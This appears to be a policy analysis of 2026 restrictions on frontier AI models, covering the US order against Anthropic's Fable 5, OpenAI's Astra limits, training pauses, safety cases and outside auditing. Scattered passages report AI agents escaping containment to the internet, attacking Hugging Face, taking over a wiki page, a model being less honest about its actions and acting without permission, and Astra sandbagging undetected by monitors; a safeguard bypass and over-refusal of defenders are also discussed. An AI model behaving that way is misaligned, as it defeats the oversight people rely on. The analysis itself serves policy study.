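| Naming the exact threat | No | It takes an hour, and every later check depends on it |
| Expert assessment | The full version can | Officials can telephone a few specialists first |
| List of alternatives | Detailed reasons can | An official who has considered no alternative has not judged the measure necessary |
| Hearing | Yes, briefly | Delay may let the harm happen |
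| Time limit and review date | No | They cost nothing to set, and supporters of a measure may resist adding them later |
| Gathering data | No | Nobody can reconstruct how people used the model before the restriction |
| Conditions for lifting | For days or weeks | Testers may first need to learn what they can measure |
| Right to appeal | No, though a full trial can | A mistaken order may do its harm within days |
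| Independent audit | Yes | There must first be something to examine |

A postponed safeguard needs its own deadline. EU product law requires the later hearing to take place "as soon as possible" and the review to be prompt, but officials can interpret both requirements loosely. Under a stricter rule, an emergency restriction would lapse unless the authority published its reasons within a few days and heard the affected parties within, say, two weeks. The authority could still renew the restriction after the hearing, using whatever evidence it had by then.

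## Was the 2026 order that shut off Claude Fable 5 justified?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed an emergency restriction on two of Anthropic's models with no hearing, no published reasons and no end date. It lifted the restriction 18 days later. Whether the order was justified depends on how dangerous the models were and what else officials could have done. Officials and Anthropic described the danger very differently.

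### From launch to return

The government and Anthropic were already at odds before the models went on sale. In April, Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model only to selected organisations, to find and repair flaws in important software under a programme called Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government later approved 111 organisations for access, but that Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

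Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the workaround to White House officials during a call about something else.

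The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to repair the bypass or withdraw the model. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main terms. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to a "foreign person" anywhere. That term covers people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, so the order also applied to some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

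On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safeguard classifier.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government has published little about the danger it saw. In his letter, Lutnick cited possible use of the models by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report summarised in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order was not a response to a phone call. He said it reflected "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026), but did not describe that evaluation.

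The fullest account of the government's position came from David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI official. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote on X that the bypass defeated the safeguards separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He argued that anything that lets people operate a cyber weapon must count as serious. He presented this as his belief after talking to people inside and outside government, so it isn't an official finding. Unnamed sources also told Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access. Nobody has published evidence of this, and Anthropic says the White House did not raise it when they discussed the bypass.

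Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose from the order, called the bypass narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code.

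Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, supported this account. Anthropic had shown her the report on the bypass but, she said, was not paying her. In a passage from The Atlantic reproduced by Willison (2026), she describes the report as showing "the model working as intended" for cyber defence.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that less capable models could also produce what the Amazon researchers obtained, but they reveal less about what else the technique could do. A task that even a small model can complete can't show how much more a stronger one could achieve. To learn whether the technique gave access to Mythos-level abilities, testers would have to try it on tasks that weaker models fail. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but it does not describe such a test.

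### What officials could have done instead

According to Sacks, officials first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or take the model down, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" when he refused. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that officials also called the order a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate. But a person familiar with Anthropic told her that the company had 90 minutes to act and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

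Both accounts could be true, since a day of calls can include a 90-minute ultimatum. It is unclear whether Amodei refused to fix the bypass at all or only refused to take the model down in the meantime. Developers can't normally train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes, so in practice the officials were probably demanding withdrawal. Herrera and Nolan add that officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think no developer can currently build.

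Officials had other options, although they knew little about how well some of them would work.

| Alternative | What people knew on 12 June | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Fable 5 on sale during a repair | Anthropic thought the bypass was narrow; nobody knew how long a repair would take | Anthropic had a new classifier by 30 June |
| Make the existing classifier block more security work at once | It already blocked many harmless requests | The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests |
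| Suspend Fable 5 but leave Mythos 5 with trusted partners | The government had approved 111 organisations and distrusted at least one later addition | Lutnick let approved organisations back on 26 June |
| Exclude only certain countries and military-intelligence users | Anthropic already blocked access from China, but could not reliably check nationality | Lutnick lifted the controls for all countries |
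| Issue the same order with an expiry date | Officials could renew it if the danger remained | The order lasted 18 days |

Officials may also have doubted that Anthropic would fix the vulnerability properly. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official said the company's handling of it had damaged the government's trust. Distrust of a developer can be a good reason for a tighter measure, because alternatives that rely on the developer's promises then offer less protection. But a government that acts on distrust should be able to say what the developer did wrong.

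### Would a milder measure have been enough?

On the same-protection reading, an alternative counts only if it protects people at least as well as the measure chosen. Whether the order passes depends on which danger it was meant to prevent. If that was the reported bypass, the earlier formula for the share of harm averted, (r − 1)/r, applies when r is the ratio of the bypassed model's help to that of other available models. If Anthropic is right that they give the same help, r is 1 and the shutdown averts no harm. Leaving Fable 5 on sale would then have protected people equally well at a much lower burden, so the order fails this test.

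If the order was meant to prevent bypasses that nobody had found yet, it passes, because no classifier protects as well as taking the model offline. By that reasoning, though, a government could shut down any capable model. Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow bypasses would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Nolan reports a partial answer from an administration official, who told Axios that other models on the market did not exceed the capability level Mythos had reached, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government first.

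The order is hardest to defend in its coverage of Mythos 5. The bypass defeated safeguards on Fable 5, so it doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which was available only to partners whom Anthropic had deliberately given fewer restrictions. Officials may have been concerned about the growing list of partners, but they could have asked Anthropic to remove the organisations they distrusted. Anthropic had already cut off one telecommunications firm at their request, according to a person close to the company.

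Two weeks later, Lutnick concluded that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He cited progress in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. Neither seems closely related to whether a power company or bank was a safe user. Anthropic may be partly responsible for this part of the burden, since checking nationality at a limited number of partner organisations looks easier than checking the general public's. However, the order also barred foreign employees at those partners and at Anthropic itself.

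The target reading requires a level of protection set beforehand, and the government had not published one. If the target was a safeguard that nobody could bypass, only a shutdown would have met it. But officials accepted a weaker safeguard on 30 June, when they allowed Fable 5 back even though Anthropic was saying publicly that people would find more bypasses.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company had trained the classifier to recognise that technique, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it would block a new one. Anthropic also says that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards may already have met whatever standard the department applied on 30 June. But officials may have relied on more than the classifier.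 According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to report malicious activity to the government.

One drawback of the repair is that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but gives no figure for the increase. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, so users generally get a weaker model's answer instead of none. In July, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" for stopping defenders while the flaws they were looking for remained in the software. Without a false-positive rate for security staff, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the shutdown's burden on those staff the repair removed.

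In the running example, which uses invented figures, suspension has a lower expected loss than the classifier once the probability of a general bypass exceeds about 0.16, but a lower expected loss than vetted access only above about 0.45. An official who considered only suspension or business as usual could therefore have chosen suspension on much weaker evidence than one who also considered vetted access.

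There is too little public evidence to determine whether officials had to take Fable 5 off the market on 12 June. To settle that, their risk assessment would have to show what the bypass could do on harder tasks, or what evidence they had of foreign access. It is easier to judge their decision to issue the order without an end date. The same order with a two-week expiry would have given the same protection, because officials could have renewed it if the danger remained. It would also have burdened customers slightly less, because they would have known when the next decision was due. Anthropic might have been tempted to wait for the order to expire instead of repairing the bypass, but the possibility of renewal would have removed most of that temptation.

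### An export law applied to access

Lutnick acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Under a "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The regulations also let the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that certain exports now need a licence. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) therefore considers the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

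Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged its legal framework plausible on its face but distinguished between controlling the model's weights and controlling its answers. A model's weights are the clearest case of technology that the government can control, but customers never receive them. A control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might have been needed for the repair. Dangerous answers from the model might also count as technology if they help people build or use controlled items. He argues that to stop all foreign access because of such answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

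It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which the Commerce Department's export bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought the bureau lacked that power.

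Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the reply that access might gradually transfer the technology, because a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to train its own. The essay finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

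One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but he restricted foreigners from every country. A Canadian hospital therefore needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence agency. Officials could defend the wider ban by arguing that spies can pose as Canadians and that Anthropic couldn't tell the difference, but Lutnick did not make that argument in the letter.

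The order's aim is also in dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the government had labelled it a supply-chain risk. After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the decision to cut ties with the company. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, asked whether "objective national security concerns" or something else lay behind the controls. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier dispute. Hostility among some officials makes the lack of published reasons more damaging, though it does not prove that the danger was a pretext.

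### The case for speed and secrecy

Supporters of the order can argue that officials had no time for a normal procedure. If foreign intelligence services knew of the bypass, each day of consultation would have given them another day to use it. Publishing the technical reasons could have taught others how to repeat the bypass. Mayer Brown criticizes the order's legal basis but accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities supported the concern about foreign military intelligence. It adds that the department used the tools it had and could still replace them with more tailored controls. Officials also used the shutdown well in one respect, because government testers examined the safeguards before Fable 5 returned.

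This argument justifies acting before a hearing and keeping the technique from the public, but not withholding the reasons from Anthropic, which had already heard about the bypass from Amazon. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington within two days, so the company got something like the hearing that EU product law requires after an urgent measure, but its customers did not. Despite the urgency, Lutnick could have named the exact threat or set a review date, since either would have taken only a few sentences.

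On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked which tests supported the order, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, what would make the department restore access, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public-notice process for identifying emerging technologies. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting, so secrecy was no reason to refuse. In July, Kessler told the House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

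Security specialists asked the government to lift the order in *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (Stamos et al., 2026). They wanted any regulation of models to rest on scientific evaluations, give developers time to fix faults, and apply "only to the minimal extent necessary" for public safety. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* counted 126 signatures. Many signatories used such models at work, so they knew how the order hindered defenders but also had an interest in ending it. They argued that the order had no safety benefit to offset this harm. Their letter gives no method for finding the minimal restriction when officials and developers disagree about the danger, as they did on 12 June.

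### What followed

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control laws. The case might have forced the government to explain the order. But the company dropped it after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the company's law firm. The court therefore did not rule on whether the department can treat access to a model as an export.

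The government now relies mainly on an executive order of 2 June that lets developers voluntarily give it access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't do so. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) describes this as a voluntary framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Developers still can't look up what level of protection would be enough to avoid those controls.

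Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass implies a low score on added ability, but its score for ease of discovery could be higher, since researchers found it within days of the launch. The published outline does not include a method for combining the four scores or a total that would justify withdrawing a model. The companies drafting the system would also be subject to it, which gives them a reason to set the threshold high.

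The Commerce Department has since made an interim rule, reported on 16 November, that tightens control of chip sales to foreign data centres (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule does not settle when a foreigner's use of an American model requires a licence.

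## How do AI developers justify restricting their own models?

Developers also restrict their models without a government order, and they have often published more of their reasoning than the Commerce Department did when it shut off Fable 5. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025. Such policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards.

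Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has reached the threshold for stronger safeguards. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly applied those safeguards anyway, because they could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold.

### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic reasoned this way in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules, assigned AI Safety Levels based on a model's abilities. The third level, ASL-3, combined classifiers against weapons requests with more than 100 security controls to keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights. A model needed ASL-3 if it had reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below that threshold.

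Anthropic said it did not know whether Claude Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 safeguards. Its main argument for using them was that its models were getting closer to needing them. It had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, could do without them, but it thought the next ones might not. It also wanted to practise running the safeguards before they became necessary.

The announcement does not compare ASL-3 with milder options, but Anthropic did keep the measure narrow. The classifiers target long, step-by-step help that goes beyond what people can get without a language model, rather than single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic also gives some users access to models without these classifiers. The company said it "may remove or adjust" the protections if further tests show that Opus 4 is below the threshold, but it set no date for deciding.

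In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for its user. OpenAI's voluntary safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines a model's biological capability as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but took the precaution of treating it as High. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review.

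*Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, called OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT Agent a significant step. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review by the website AI Lab Watch, found that the agent performed similarly to earlier OpenAI models such as o3. If so, test scores alone do not explain why OpenAI gave the agent a rating it had not given o3.

OpenAI soon used almost the same words to give GPT-5 the same rating. By December 2025, according to the news brief *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), the company was assuming that new models in general could pose a High risk. It now started from precaution, whatever the tests of a particular model showed.

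Under the framework, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements if it confirms that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

### Astra's restricted access

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches Critical, the level above High, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI based its assessment on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion.

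For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and monitored the rest. That was a reasonable middle course while the model's rating was uncertain, but OpenAI alone decided which work met the rules.

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI had firmer evidence. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, the company built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened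 browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with safeguards for general users. At first only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to add other defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This restriction is much less burdensome than withholding the whole model, and it has stronger evidence behind it than the 2025 restrictions did. But OpenAI did not publish a comparison with other ways of limiting access, such as admitting all verified defenders at once. It promised to expand access and reduce unnecessary interruptions without saying when it would do so or what test results would lead it to.

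OpenAI's framework includes a version of the least-restrictive test. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, should try to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. This version of the test is closest to the target reading, since the safeguards only have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it gives no figure for how much risk may remain. OpenAI can therefore decide what counts as sufficient after seeing what its safeguards achieve.

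### Can a developer ever rule anything out?

A "cannot rule out" standard reverses the burden of proof inside the company. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. It would release the model without restrictions if its rule were to restrict only when it is 95 per cent sure the ability is present, but would restrict the model if its rule were to do so unless it is 95 per cent sure the ability is absent. The two rules give opposite results for every estimate between 5 and 95 per cent.

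In March 2025, OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, criticised the company for leaning towards the first rule. He objected to a company post about the 2019 release of GPT-2 because, according to Fortune's summary, it made the company favour releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Four months later, OpenAI applied something like the second rule to ChatGPT agent.

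There is good reason to put the burden of proof on developers, because they have the weights, run the tests and can pay for more of them. They also lose revenue when they restrict a model needlessly, so they have a reason not to exaggerate the danger. Their users, however, cannot run the tests needed to lift the restriction.

One objection is that a literal reading of the standard would keep a model restricted forever, whatever the test results, because nobody can ever rule out a danger. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it. Models may also hide what they can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors detecting it.

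Developers do not interpret it so literally. Anthropic decided that Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 and that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, and OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High but not Critical. Both companies therefore accept some doubt, but they do not quantify it as a probability in these announcements. OpenAI's framework leaves the decision to "holistic judgment", so an outsider cannot tell whether the company accepted the same amount of doubt in each case.

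OpenAI also limits which possible dangers it tracks. There must be a plausible path from a model's ability to severe harm, tests must be able to measure that ability, and the harm must be new and either immediate or irreparable. These criteria exclude mere conjecture, as the EU court did in *Pfizer*.

The biology threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021. As an invented example, a model might triple a novice's chance of success compared with those tools, while open-weight models already multiply it by 2.5. A perfect restriction would avert (3 − 1)/3, or 67 per cent, of the harm when measured against the 2021 tools, but only (3 − 2.5)/3, or 17 per cent, when measured against what attackers can use now. The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider other developers' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, which could correct the comparison if it gives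 them enough weight.

### What defenders lose

OpenAI said before the launch that Astra's safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", including for defensive security work. The safeguards can also interrupt work that seems unrelated to security, especially when an agent runs for a long time. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that people using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review a flagged action and continue. If a company has built Astra into its own software, the task stops. A security team's overnight code scan could end after ten minutes, and the team might not find out until morning.

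OpenAI found the two previously unknown browser flaws because its staff could use Astra without the usual limits, and it began reporting them to the software's maintainers. Those limits may have kept outside researchers without special access from finding others.

Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Path to Astra* gives no matching figure for legitimate security requests, so readers cannot judge the burden on defenders. Attackers can also keep trying, whereas an honest defender may give up after the first refusal. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

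OpenAI refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. This targets the restriction more precisely if the company identifies attackers correctly. But it could mistake a penetration tester for an attacker, and *Path to Astra* describes no way to contest a risk rating. Daybreak Blue can ease the restrictions for defenders OpenAI admits, but small firms and independent researchers may find it harder to prove who they are. An appeals process with a short deadline for decisions would help them without giving attackers general access.

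### Pausing training and shelving a release

In 2026 OpenAI also restricted its own development. The trigger was its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

| Restriction | Reason | What OpenAI stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible cyber abilities | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release; its largest planned run for longer | The largest run restarted on 28 August under new security rules |
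| September pause | On 20 September an agent in training got limited internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | The pause lasted 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception and more unauthorised actions in tests | The planned public release | OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in August, the company isolated its training systems more strictly and extended monitoring to all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. If a serious alarm sounds, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule applies the "cannot rule out" standard but adds a deadline and names the group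 of people who must act, both of which the capability ratings lack.

The changes did not prevent the next escape, in which an agent exploited a fault in the system that translates internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI later built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The September incident was strong evidence for a pause because OpenAI had seen its containment fail. A short pause also gave engineers time to find the fault, and customers could keep using the models already on sale.

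OpenAI's decision to pull GPT-6.1 Astra was much easier to justify than most restrictions, because the company had test results showing that the model was worse than the one it would replace. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking for permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces her account and adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The decision was also easier to justify because customers still had GPT-6 Astra and lost only the improvements that the new version would have brought.

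Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that the August pause was a positive sign because developers need enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her view, notes that the public has no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic will take that time.

On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said it now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. By December, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. The company said no safety incident had prompted the delay, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

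### If one developer stops and the others do not

Anthropic once committed to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

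Its argument was that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if others carried on without strong safeguards. A simple model shows when this is true. Suppose a developer stops offering a model, a share d of the dangerous use moves to a rival, and each such use causes k times as much harm there because the rival's safeguards are weaker. The pause averts a share

1 − dk

of the original harm. If 80 per cent of the use moves and the rival's service is 1.5 times as dangerous, dk is 1.2 and the pause increases the harm by 20 per cent. If only 40 per cent moves, the pause averts 40 per cent of it.

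This argument is weaker for accidents during training. If OpenAI stops a training run, the agents in that run cannot escape, and a rival's run would probably have gone ahead anyway. Very little of the danger moves to the rival, so d is close to zero. Anthropic can still argue that a developer that falls behind loses influence over safety standards and access to the models its safety researchers need to study. That loss is harder to measure, and it would be much smaller for a two-week pause than for a two-year one.

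Critics answer that a promise to pause matters most in a close race, which is when the new policy releases Anthropic from it. Every developer can use the same argument, so all may continue even if each would prefer that all stopped. As written, OpenAI's framework limits this problem because it requires the company to stay more protective than the rival whose conduct it cites. OpenAI's pauses in August and September showed that a leading developer could stop briefly while competitors continued.

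A conditional promise could address part of Anthropic's concern. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi proposed that Anthropic hold back its next large models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Anthropic would give up some of its lead but not fall behind. The promise would need a public measure of who is ahead, or Anthropic alone would decide when a rival had caught up.

### What a safety case can show

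A developer can also be asked to justify deploying a model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such an argument breaks a general claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. For a chatbot, the general claim might be that novices cannot use it to make a biological weapon. The smaller claims might be that a classifier blocks dangerous requests and that monitoring catches people who get past the classifier.

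Setting out the claims this way exposes the assumptions that they depend on. Suppose the classifier misses 5 per cent of attackers and the monitoring misses 20 per cent. If the two failures are independent, only 1 per cent of attackers get past both. But if everyone skilled enough to beat the classifier can also beat the monitoring, 5 per cent do. A developer that claimed 1 per cent would need evidence that the failures are independent, as well as evidence for the two error rates.

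*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes two main arguments. A developer can argue that a weak model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, but for a stronger model it has to argue that safeguards will work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause one. OpenAI could no longer make the first argument about cyberattacks once it rated Astra as Critical. The second is harder to support because it depends on how attackers and the model itself will behave.

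OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have to complete structured safety documents before starting or continuing frontier reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is difficult. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use or release of the finished model.

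The document would cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team would write a dissenting report, and the training team would have to reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and each could veto the run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, adds that a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alarm in time. If someone found a new flaw that undermined the case, OpenAI would have to start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

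The vetoes put the burden of proof on those who want to train. They also increase false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly stopped 10 per cent of safe runs, independently, together they would stop 27 per cent. The reviewers are unlikely to be independent, since they work for the same company, read the same document and face the same commercial pressure. The board's Safety and Security Committee could see the case, and auditors would get enough access to check it. Customers and the public would have no right of appeal, although OpenAI proposed to publish its findings after investigating serious incidents.

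Thezvi was unsure the guidelines would be enough but thought fully implementing them would be a great improvement. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. A published safety case with the dissenting report attached would be the next useful evidence, because outsiders could compare it with what later happened.

### Who can check the developers?

Outsiders cannot verify most of a company's claims about its own safeguards. In 2025, AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* called a claim to have met OpenAI's High security standard "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Companies can also omit embarrassing information. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it.

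Embedded evaluators could reduce this problem. They are outside specialists who work within a company and examine its models during development, so they can see failures that the company never announces. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's 2025 framework had promised outside testing only when the company thought a model warranted it and when such testing was "available and feasible".

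Evaluators can check only what the company lets them see. They provide assurance if they can choose their own tests, publish without permission and report a danger to someone who can stop the work. An evaluator who signs a strict confidentiality agreement may know that a restriction is too loose or too tight and be unable to tell anyone affected by it. Customers who lose access can appeal to the evaluators only if the company gives evaluators that role.

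On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures could catch a company that ignores its own rules. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it gives a defender refused by a safeguard no right to a hearing and a citizen who thinks a model too dangerous no way to challenge its release. Laws that require audits give outsiders a firmer basis for checking companies.

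In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Common standards would address part of Anthropic's argument about competition, because a careful company would lose less to its rivals if all had to meet the same requirements.

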